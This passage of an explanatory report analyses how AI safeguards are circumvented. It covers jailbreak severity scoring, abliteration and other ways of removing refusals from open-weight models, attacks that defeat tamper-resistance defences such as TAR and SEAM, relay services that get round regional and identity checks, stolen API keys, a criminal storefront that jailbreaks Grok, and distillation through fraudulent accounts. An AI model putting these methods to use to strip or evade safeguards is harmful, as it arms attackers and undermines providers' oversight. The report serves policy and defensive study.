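Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. Suppose that a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw that month, and that no other tool could have found it. The attacker would have gained something new, so capability gain would be above zero and the other three axes would add to the score. If a jailbreak got the same finding from a model today, capability gain would be zero and the rating would fall to CJS-0, even though the model's behaviour was the same, because the flaw is now well known and every scanner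 detects it.

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's bypass would also score zero for capability gain. The finding would then probably rate as only informational on the scale Anthropic has drafted, even though it caused the company to lose its best model for more than two weeks.

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still a sensible way to decide how urgently to fix it, but it is less useful for judging the total danger. If a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the severity score of a Fable jailbreak would fall towards zero, even though attackers as a group would be better equipped.

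The four axes that CNAS proposed on June 26 overlap with Anthropic's but do not match them exactly.

| What assessors want to know | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works for | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work an attack then takes | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
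| Whether it lasts through long, multi-step tasks | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth matters for a model like Fable because a real cyberattack takes many steps, and a jailbreak that produces one forbidden answer may fail before the attack is complete. CNAS's universality axis also covers jailbreaks that work across unrelated fields, such as hacking and biological weapons, while Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity.

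CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported attack and try it on other companies' models, though it offers no scoring formula. Under that proposal, a body other than Anthropic would have checked in June whether weaker models could do the same.

### Whether the ban sent users to Chinese models

*Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reported on June 16 that some analysts predicted the ban would benefit Chinese open-weight models, which the US government can't switch off. The Chinese company Z.ai was already using the ban to promote its new open-weight model, GLM-5.2. If users moved to these models because of the ban, that would be displacement caused by a government safeguard.

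The figures most relevant to this claim come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post about the episode, used OpenRouter's daily data to calculate each company's weekly share of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.

| Week in June 2026 | What happened | Total tokens | Anthropic's share | GLM's share as listed |
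|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | Before Fable's release | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% |
| 9–15 | Fable released and withdrawn | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% |
| 16–22 | GLM-5.2 released | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | Fable still unavailable | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% |

Anthropic's share fell by 1.5 percentage points compared with the week before Fable's launch. The post's figure, a loss of 3.1 points that went mainly to GLM, is larger because the launch had inflated the starting share. Anthropic's traffic was 5.63 trillion tokens in the last week of June, down from 5.95 trillion in launch week but up from roughly 4.6 trillion the week before launch.

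GLM's 0% is also wrong. The post's own daily table lists an older model, GLM-5.1, at about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the total. The listed companies' shares add up to almost 100% in the first two weeks, which leaves no room for GLM or any smaller company, but they add up to about 95% in the last week. Some of the apparent decline in Anthropic's share may therefore come from inconsistent counting.

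Developers who wanted to leave because of the ban could have switched to GLM-5.1 at once, but daily figures show that its traffic stayed below normal from Saturday, June 13 to Monday, June 15. It jumped on June 16, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to developers, according to OpenRouter's *Z.ai* (2026). A new model attracts people who want to try it, with or without a ban. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* dates the start of the GLM-5.2 rollout to June 13, the day after the order. Z.ai must therefore have built the model before the ban, though the company may have benefited from the timing.

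OpenRouter's data can't show what most Fable users did. According to its notes, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) leaves out traffic sent directly to a model's developer and does not measure users or spending. Someone who lost Fable in Anthropic's app and went back to Opus 4.8 would not appear in the figures. Opus 4.8 was the easiest substitute, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models, and few businesses could have come to depend on Fable in three days.

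Chinese models had also been gaining share for months before the ban. By mid-April they accounted for more than half of the tokens tracked in Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). Among US companies using OpenRouter, Chinese models' share had been above 30% every week since February 8, compared with an average of 11% over the previous 12 months, according to CNBC figures that Human Progress quotes.

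Price explains much of this. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens when Fable cost $50. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* describes Lindy, a startup that moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and says it saves millions. The trend continued after the ban ended. In August, with Fable back on sale, Fortune (2026) put US models at about 30% of OpenRouter traffic, down from roughly 70% a year earlier.

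Spending gives a different picture from token counts. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic took over 60% of spending on Vercel's similar service in every month from December 2025, including June, and 65.1% in July. Customers willing to pay Anthropic's prices do not seem to have left in large numbers.

The ban may have persuaded some developers to try GLM-5.2, but these figures don't distinguish them from people drawn by a new, cheap model. The ban may also have a slower effect that wouldn't show up in two weeks of traffic. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told Gordon that companies and governments would start to reconsider building on any one model now that Washington had shown it could restrict access by nationality.

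## Removing refusals from open-weight models

Z.ai's GLM models gained traffic while Fable was unavailable. Because the models are open-weight, people can also remove their refusals. Z.ai can't patch a modified copy on someone else's computer the way Anthropic can patch a jailbreak for Claude.

### Why refusals can be removed

Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse some requests, with far fewer examples than it learned its knowledge from. Users can therefore remove the refusals and keep the knowledge, and they can do this in several ways.

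Some people fine-tune the model on examples in which a chatbot answers everything. Others merge its weights with those of a model that already lacks refusals. A third technique, abliteration, edits the weights directly, without further training. It grew out of 2024 research by Andrew Arditi and colleagues. They studied 13 chat models and found that a single pattern of internal activity largely determined whether each model refused (Young, 2026, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*). When they suppressed the pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing and otherwise behaved much as before.

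### From hobby projects to a paid service

Hobbyists began publishing "uncensored" models in 2023. They took collections of chatbot conversations, deleted the ones in which the chatbot refused, and fine-tuned a model on the rest. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025), a study of how criminals use such models, found 42 new ones on the hosting site Hugging Face in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025.

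Removal was already cheap by 2024, when one team stripped most of the protections from a model with 70 billion parameters for under $200. Abliteration made it cheaper still, and tools have since automated most of the work. According to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, a tool called Heretic can remove a model's refusals in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice sells AI security, told NPR that this used to be work for a senior data scientist but now takes only a $400 laptop. A laptop at that price is probably enough only for small models.

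Large models need hardware that few individuals own. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. The article treats this as a logistical problem that offers no lasting safety, because someone with enough hardware could run a model stripped of its refusals in a permissive country and sell access to it.

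By September a startup in Palo Alto, California, was selling something similar. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the startup, Abliteration, had removed the refusals from GLM-5.3 a month after Z.ai released it. Customers send requests to Abliteration's computers, so they don't have to download or alter anything. The company says its models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

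The company Abliteration launched a cheaper version of its "unrestricted AI" in October (Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*). Other firms now offer similar access. AllModels' vendor page, *Abliterated Model Router*, advertises GLM and DeepSeek models with their refusals removed, available from several hosts through one connection. A year earlier, a search of OpenRouter's 529 models found only one uncensored model.

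### The makers' reasons

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, calls safety training "censorship". He told NPR that very few companies decide what is acceptable, and that power will be permanently entrenched if only the powerful have unrestricted models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes him as saying that removal simply "turns a model into an answering machine". Arditi, whose research made the technique possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about it.

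Some makers of removal tools object to state censorship. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) notes that the developers of one such tool, DECCP, originally built it to remove censorship from Chinese models. The tool also removes refusals about weapons or fraud, because it acts on refusals in general.

Abliteration says it serves defenders. In SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a co-founder who goes by Devon says defenders need to model bad actors to "move as fast as possible". The company's own page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists security testers, content moderation teams and government contractors as intended customers. The company also promises there not to keep customers' data by default. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic partly to catch attackers, so Abliteration's promise appeals both to a bank testing its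 own systems and to a criminal, since neither wants a provider to keep its data.

Gizmodo thinks Abliteration is aiming at developers annoyed by refusals, especially Fable's. If so, the wide safety margin that blocked programmers' harmless requests also created demand for a competitor's product.

Sex seems to be a bigger motive than any of these. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of 11,598 models and found 3,446 that advertised erotic or other adult role play, compared with 413 that advertised offensive cybersecurity.

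### How many stripped models there are

Published counts differ widely, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

| Source | Date | What the count covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WYSU | 2024 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | About 600 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Text models without effective safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Text models whose listings contain words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" | 8,608 |
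| WYSU | May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" | Over 6,500 |

Only the two WYSU figures measure the same thing at different times, and they show a tenfold increase in about two years. The lower totals in 2026 reflect narrower definitions and don't mean that the supply shrank.

The count of 8,608 comes from *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), the most detailed survey of these models. Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions of Hugging Face repositories, which usually hold one model each, for about 18 terms. One term was "roleplay", so the total includes some models that were built for storytelling and may never have had their refusals removed. The search would also have missed any model without refusals whose name, tags and description contained none of the terms.

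Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts, which an AI model drafted and Sokhansanj edited. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its compliance ratings matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7% of a sample of 300. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Size made no consistent difference, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters did as well as models several times larger.

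The gap between 80.0% and 19.2% leaves little doubt that the modified models complied more often, but 80.0% is not the share of dangerous requests that a typical model with its refusals removed will answer. Sokhansanj counted partial answers as compliance. Some prompts were unsafe only under Chinese rules. One asked for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, which many people outside China would want a model to write. On plainly harmful instructions, compliance rose from about zero to more than 75%, though this category had only a handful of prompts. The selection of the 20 models also favoured large, recent ones that looked modified, so the sample was not random.

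Lin and colleagues put harmful questions to 84 models they had classified as uncensored, which answered 69% without refusing, compared with 23% for 22 censored models. *Guardrails Under Test* reports a trial in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism put questions about terrorism to 27 models. The two models whose refusals had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

Removing a model's refusals makes less difference on topics where it already answers most requests. In the same trial, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning and autonomous operations.

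### Why downloads do not measure harm

By September 2025, Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads of the models in Sokhansanj's survey, slightly more than for one popular ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads and 20 supplied 85.8%. Removing these accounts would not necessarily cut off the supply, because they are distributors, and some mainly convert other people's models into convenient formats. The people who remove the refusals could upload their models elsewhere.

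The download total is also a poor measure of how many people use stripped models. Hugging Face counts a new download each time someone loads a model onto a newly rented computer, so it can count one user many times. It doesn't count copies that users pass to friends. Download counts were missing for 837 of the repositories.

Lin and colleagues' totals are even less useful for this purpose, because their definition covers models that were never trained to refuse, and using such a model does not work around a safeguard. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model. Their ten most downloaded models, most of them general-purpose, account for nearly half of all the downloads they counted.

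Lin and colleagues also looked for uses of these models, which is closer to measuring harm. They found 52 web applications that ran on them, of which 37 offered adult role play, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some offered both. They also found 229 open-source applications on GitHub and classified 14 as malicious, but all 14 were for adult role play or storytelling. Much of this material may be legal fiction for adults, but some is seriously harmful, including role play that involves child sexual abuse. A search of about 16,000 listings in three underground forums found 32 that mentioned these models, most of them advertisements for criminal services.

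The models run on private computers, so developers can't see what people ask them. Most other evidence of how people use them is anecdotal. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and that a cybercrime forum user recommended Heretic to someone who wanted to make scam calls. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people used AI as an assistant, but that figure covers all kinds of AI tools.

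### What removal costs the model

Abliteration's website says that GLM-5.3's reasoning and coding abilities "carry over unchanged". Tests of other models whose refusals were removed show that some abilities survive better than others. A popular abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 83.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 84.4% for the original. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions whose popular answer is wrong, its score fell from 40.3% to 34.5%.

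Removing refusals can also change unrelated behaviour. In one 2026 experiment, abliterated versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3 predicted weekly movements in 60 Polish share prices, a task the original models never refused. The abliterated versions were 12 and 7 percentage points more optimistic than the originals, and used fewer words of uncertainty when asked to criticise their own predictions. Neither the original nor the altered models showed any skill at picking shares. For someone who uses an altered model to make decisions, such changes may matter more than a slightly lower exam score, and they are harder to notice.

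Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily make it better at the tasks it used to refuse, such as writing malware. In an experiment Young cites, removing refusals raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

This is less reassuring as open-weight models improve. In September 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after its safety restrictions were removed.

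### Training models to resist tampering

One defence is to train refusals that survive attempts to remove them. The developer of the newest removal method in Heretic says older methods are often inadequate against the latest models, which might suggest that ordinary safety training is already getting harder to undo.

Young tested this on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release, mostly from the same family. He altered every model using the same tool and the same limited search effort, then counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each one still refused. After the older methods, the newer releases' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors'. After the newest method, the range was from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Removal had therefore become harder for some families but not for others. Each result for the newest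 method comes from a single run, and an attacker who searched for longer might remove more refusals.

Researchers have also designed defences against tampering. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterwards. SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model. Both defences assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model.

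Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, dropped that assumption. They tried abliteration and another cheap attack, which starts the model's answer for it. Neither involves fine-tuning. Across several models and three sets of harmful prompts, success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. These are the ranges for abliteration on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

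| Defence | Harmful answers before the attack | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 5–13% | 85–97% |
| SEAM | 0–2% | 73–96% |
| TAR | 4–29% | 26–62% |

SEAM gave almost no protection. TAR did better, but its results are less certain than they appear in the table. For one set of prompts, Kuo and colleagues give a success rate of 33% in one place and 77% in another, apparently for the same attack. They also counted a prompt as a success if any of up to 96 altered versions of the model answered it, which makes the attack look more effective. Still, an attacker who tried only ten promising versions, chosen in advance, kept about 85% of the success on average.

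The defences failed because the attacker only had to stop the model from refusing, not teach it anything new. They also tended to make models worse at following ordinary instructions, so adopting one would have given honest users a worse product for limited protection. Kuo and colleagues propose adding abliteration to the attacks simulated in training, which reduced attack success rates by 10–20%.

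Defences aimed specifically at abliteration have had better reported results. Young describes one that plants decoys to mislead the removal tool, cutting an attack's success rate on a Llama model from 88.7% to 18%. Another lets the attacker remove the refusals but makes most of the model's answers to hazardous questions false. This resembles the hidden safeguard that Anthropic dropped from Fable and has the same drawback, since a legitimate researcher using a model whose refusals have been removed would get false answers without warning.

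Most of these defences protect or disguise the pattern that Arditi and colleagues found. Heretic's newest method doesn't look for that pattern, so those defences may be much less effective against it, as SEAM was when attackers stopped fine-tuning. *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that no developer of open-weight models has publicly shown refusals that people can't remove.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

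If a developer filters material about biological weapons out of the training data, the model can provide little information on the subject even after all its refusals are removed. WYSU reports early research in which such filtering reduced how often models gave information that could be used for harm. This is consistent with the tenfold gain in resistance that Bengio and colleagues cite.

Developers have to filter the data before training, so the method does nothing about models that people have already downloaded. It also suits some dangers better than others. Instructions for growing a particular pathogen are a small part of the training text, and most users won't miss them if they are removed. But hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, and a model trained without persuasive writing couldn't write a scam email or much else. *Guardrails Under Test* similarly argues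 that a model trained to reason like a chemist will understand explosives.

Users can also restore some of the material the developer filtered out, by fine-tuning the model on it or giving the model documents that contain it. They first have to find the material and recognise that it is accurate, which novices may not manage. Filtering is therefore likely to hinder novices much more than experts.

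### What hosting sites allow

Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that has only had its refusals removed doesn't clearly fall under this rule, because its maker may have designed it to answer any request.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, available to users who accepted some conditions. Another account offered a version "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose makers claimed to have tested it on ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

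If models are removed because of their names, an uploader can keep the same file online under a blander name. This would also make models stripped of refusals harder to count, since the surveys rely heavily on names and tags.

Lin and colleagues say that Hugging Face acts only when users report a model. Only 16.5% of the models they identified were labeled as not suitable for all audiences, and the label doesn't prevent downloads. A third of the models had spread to five other hosting platforms, so removing the originals would have left copies online. Weidmann is already preparing for stricter rules and told NPR that he is working to keep Heretic available if hosting sites remove abliterated models.

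Takedowns can still reduce casual use. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but that this is different from handing everyone a model with the refusals already removed. Automated tools have narrowed that difference for small models by making refusals easier to remove. The difference remains considerable for the largest models, because most people need a company to run them.

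Such companies are easier to regulate than downloaded files. Abliteration has an office, customers and computers that a government could order it to switch off. *Guardrails Under Test* recommends placing legal duties on companies that run models for others and testing, before a developer releases a model's weights, how easily its refusals can be removed. In September, according to Gizmodo, no US federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and the government's voluntary safety checks exempted open-source models.

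## Resold, stolen and disguised access

A GLM model with its refusals removed is little use to a programmer who wants Claude itself but lives in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. The programmer needs an account that Anthropic will accept, which can require a foreign phone number, a foreign bank card and a face that matches a passport. Few people would go to that much trouble for one account, but someone who sets up accounts in bulk can sell access to many others. Each additional check gives those customers another reason to pay a middleman.

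### Relay services

Chinese developers call relay services "transfer stations". *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes how they work. Customers send requests to the relay's server, outside China, and the relay forwards them to Anthropic through an account it controls. It then returns the answers and takes payment through WeChat or Alipay.

Almost nobody runs the whole chain. Some merchants register accounts in bulk, others sell phone numbers, and a few specialists study Anthropic's software for changes in how it detects abuse. The relay operator buys from these suppliers and sells to students, professors, individual developers, companies and smaller resellers. If Anthropic bans an operator's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

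Each of Anthropic's checks has a matching product or service:

| Anthropic's check | What the market supplies |
|---|---|
| Regional block | A relay server in a permitted country |
| Foreign phone number | Numbers from bulk text-message services |
| Overseas card and billing address | Card merchants who pay on the relay's behalf |
| Photo ID and live selfie, from April 2026 | Forged documents, deepfakes, or real people recruited to pass the check |
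| Account ban | A replacement from a pool of accounts |

The evidence on identity checks is the weakest. Qian's account of agents who recruit people in poorer countries is based on informal conversations and desk research. The documented precedent involves a different company, Worldcoin. Dealers sold iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. Many users may never face the check, because Anthropic asks only some of them for ID. Qian was still using Claude in mainland China through a Singapore connection and had not been asked for ID.

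Anthropic's strictness may have enlarged this market. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* notes that people in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account by using a VPN, a foreign number and an international payment method. Anthropic bans accounts it suspects of being in China, and users who take the same precautions often report losing access to Claude without warning. For them, using a relay is easier than repeatedly opening new accounts.

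But low prices also bring in customers. Relays commonly charge one yuan, about 14 US cents, for tokens that officially cost a dollar. A discount that large would attract buyers even in countries where Claude is sold openly, and those buyers would not be working around a safeguard.

Some of the discount comes from exploiting Anthropic's pricing. Relays collect the free credit that comes with new accounts, resell other people's unused allowances, or divide one $200 subscription among several customers. Some accounts were opened with stolen cards, though Qian could not verify how many. Operators can also keep the prompts and answers that pass through their servers and sell them as training data. Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit comes from these sales, but nobody has shown that operators do this systematically.

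### What relay customers receive

A relay can also save money by sending a request to a cheaper model and labelling the answer as Claude's. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They identified 17 relay services and audited three popular ones in depth, checking 24 model offerings. They used fingerprinting, which meant sending each offering crafted questions and comparing its answers with the patterns of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed, and three more differed substantially from the official model.

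Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions on a medical exam correctly when the researchers reached it through Google, but about 37% through the relays. These results don't prove fraud in every case, because fingerprinting gives probabilities and a faulty connection could also make answers worse. But they do mean that relay sales overstate how many people get past the regional block, since someone who pays for Claude may receive a relabelled Chinese model instead.

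The three audited relays also sold access to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose services people in China can use directly. Customers evidently used the relays for their low prices or the convenience of a single account, as well as for access to foreign models.

Researchers are among the buyers. Zhang and colleagues found the 17 services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted. In the audit, some relay models scored nearly twice as high for harmful answers as the official versions, while others scored lower. A safety study that used such a relay might report a weakness the named model doesn't have, or miss one it has.

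### What Anthropic can no longer see

When a relay forwards a request to Claude, Anthropic sees the relay's address and account. Requests from several unrelated customers can look like one person's work, and one customer's requests may arrive through many accounts. Any ban then applies to an account the customer never owned.

A relayed request that really reaches Claude still runs on computers controlled by Anthropic or its partners, and the same classifiers can check it. Qian therefore overstates the relay operator's power in arguing that the operator, not the American provider, controls inference (the running of the model) for these users. A relay does defeat the safeguards that depend on knowing who the customer is. It also makes patterns across requests harder to find, and finding them was one reason Anthropic gave for keeping Fable traffic for 30 days. Qian warns that a terrorist could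 use the same route as a student to avoid being traced, but describes no such case.

### Stolen keys and unprotected chatbots

Some of the access on sale is stolen. Software usually identifies itself to an AI provider with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password, and the provider bills the key's owner for any use. Thieves can copy a key from a badly secured server or a public code file.

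The cloud security company Sysdig named this kind of theft "LLMjacking" in May 2024, after observing attackers use stolen cloud credentials to reach hosted models. Sysdig, which sells protection against such attacks, estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day in the worst case, calculated from usage limits and prices.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, summarises Matt Lenhard's investigation into how relays get cheap access to models. One source is customer support chatbots that companies have left unprotected. The company pays a provider for every answer, so a reseller who can ask its chatbot arbitrary questions gets to use the model for free. Lenhard also found relays using free trials, stolen credit cards and disputed card payments.

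Stolen and legitimate access can end up in the same pool, so a buyer may not know whether a request used a trial account or was billed to a stranger. Willison notes that relays mostly run on two open-source programs, one-api and new-api, which have legitimate uses and spread requests across many keys. Zhang and colleagues found these programs, or similar ones, behind 11 of the 17 services they studied.

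Stolen access is harder for a developer to detect than a false registration. The account holder is real, has paid on time and would pass any identity check, so the only sign of trouble may be a sudden rise in use. Closing the account would also cut off the victim's own access.

Willison wants providers to offer strict spending caps, so that a key stops working once it reaches a limit its owner has set. A cap would reduce what each stolen key is worth to a reseller, though it wouldn't prevent theft. Without one, honest developers bear part of the cost. Willison was already wary of putting AI applications on the public web because of the possible bills, and he became warier after learning that resellers were looking for such applications.

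### Kriminal, a storefront for Grok

Relays mostly sell ordinary access at a discount, while criminal storefronts add a jailbreak and present the result as their own model. Kriminal, which the security company ThreatDown analysed in August 2026, advertised an AI with "no filters, no guardrails" on a website that anyone could find through Google. Kriminal told users of a cybercrime network that its AI was not a jailbroken version of someone else's model.

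ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that the code of Kriminal's website named Grok, SpaceXAI's model, as the main engine for all chats. Other models came through OpenRouter. The site also offered Claude, but the code didn't reveal how Kriminal obtained it. When ThreatDown asked Kriminal which model it was, it answered Grok 4, although the code listed versions of Grok 3. ThreatDown rightly treated that answer as only suggestive. The list of suppliers is better evidence because each name appeared beside a link to the page where the operators topped up their credit.

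The site had a limited free plan. Paid plans ranged from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800, and buyers paid in cryptocurrency without proving their identity. The site also sold dossiers on people for 55 to 90 cents each and a mode for writing code that exploits software flaws. Customers were mainly paying for the jailbreak, anonymity and a convenient interface.

Kriminal claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If both figures are true, users had sent an average of about eight messages each. Eleven subscribers to the $99 plan could send all 18,400 in a month. Either most people tried the service briefly and left, or the operators invented the numbers. ThreatDown calls Kriminal one of the most popular tools in its market, but by these figures it is a small business.

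The business model is also old. WormGPT, which appeared on criminal forums in 2023, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model released two years earlier. *Malla* (2024), by Lin, Cui and colleagues, examined 212 malicious services built on language models and identified only eight underlying models, along with 182 prompts for getting past the safeguards of public ones. Some services relied on uncensored models and others on jailbreaks of mainstream models, as Kriminal does. In SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026), Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, said that Kriminal should be judged by the model beneath the persona, because the capability remains even if the branding is discarded.

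By that standard, a criminal storefront is no more dangerous than the models it can rent and jailbreak. Kriminal's reliance on Grok fits FAR.AI's finding in July that Grok 4.5 was cheap to jailbreak. ThreatDown's evidence identifies the suppliers but doesn't show how often Kriminal's jailbreak worked or whether anyone used the answers in a successful attack.

ThreatDown argues that such services are hard to shut down because no supplier sees the whole operation. Cloudflare, which carries the site's traffic, can't tell what the traffic is for, and the payment company doesn't know what a customer bought. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, saw more, because Kriminal added the same block of text to every request to turn off the model's safeguards. SpaceXAI could filter for that text, at least until the operators reworded it, and closing the account would interrupt the main service while they found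 another.

Grok's terms, updated on August 14, forbid both jailbreaking and reselling its output. Five days later, SiliconANGLE reported that SpaceXAI had not said publicly whether it had acted against Kriminal's accounts.

### Distillation through disguised accounts

AI companies also buy access through relays. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, and since September 2025 it has refused any business that is more than half owned by companies based there. A Chinese developer that wants Claude's answers as training data therefore has to hide its identity. Training on another model's answers, known as distillation, is common and would happen without these restrictions, but the disguise is a response to them.

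In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce without attracting attention. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking across accounts for repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

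OpenAI made a similar complaint that month. According to Just Security, it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' answers.

On September 8, three US agencies extended the accusation to six companies in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists what the agencies alleged about each:

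| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count in February | The US agencies' allegation in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Extraction of reasoning and other training data |
| Alibaba | Not in the February report | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
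| StepFun | Not in the February report | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Not in the February report | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The counts don't measure how much each company gained. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of Anthropic's total, but 150,000 well-chosen examples of reasoning could be worth more than millions of routine answers.

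The account numbers also don't measure how many accounts the laboratories themselves ran. Anthropic found one relay network that managed over 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Qian thinks that Anthropic and the White House misread this market as built for a few laboratories, when most of its customers are ordinary users. The two descriptions are compatible, since laboratories can use the same relays as thousands of programmers, which makes the laboratories' traffic harder to pick out.

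Anthropic has an interest in the argument because it competes with these companies and supports US limits on selling chips to China. In its post, it argues that the companies' rapid progress depends significantly on distillation and so shouldn't count as evidence that the limits fail. Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses and account records that outsiders can't inspect. The agencies' advisory gives the attributions some support, though the agencies presumably needed the developers' records too.

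Chinese officials reject the accusation. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called a White House memo on the subject "pure slander" in April, and in September an embassy spokesman described the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that in July talks, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

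They are right that the technique is common. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that distillation is used across the industry and that American developers face lawsuits over their own use of copyrighted training material. But their defence doesn't address the false accounts. How much Chinese developers owe to distillation is also disputed. The US agencies call it the core of the Chinese developers' strategy, while two people familiar with those developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

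Anthropic also warns that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Distillation doesn't copy a classifier that runs on Anthropic's computers, but a developer can add its own refusals. The company Abliteration made a business of removing refusals from Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which shows that the model had some.

### How developers replied to distillation

Anthropic's February post describes new systems to detect distillation, stricter verification for educational, research and startup accounts, and an exchange of technical information with other developers and cloud companies. In April, the White House promised to help coordinate the defence. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology adviser, argued that abilities gained through distillation might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*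 (2026). Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories much.

The September advisory supports Uren's doubt. The agencies describe systems that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. CyberScoop reports that the agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched with a classifier against distillation. Without comparable counts from before and after the new defences, though, it's impossible to tell whether they reduced the volume of distillation or raised its cost.

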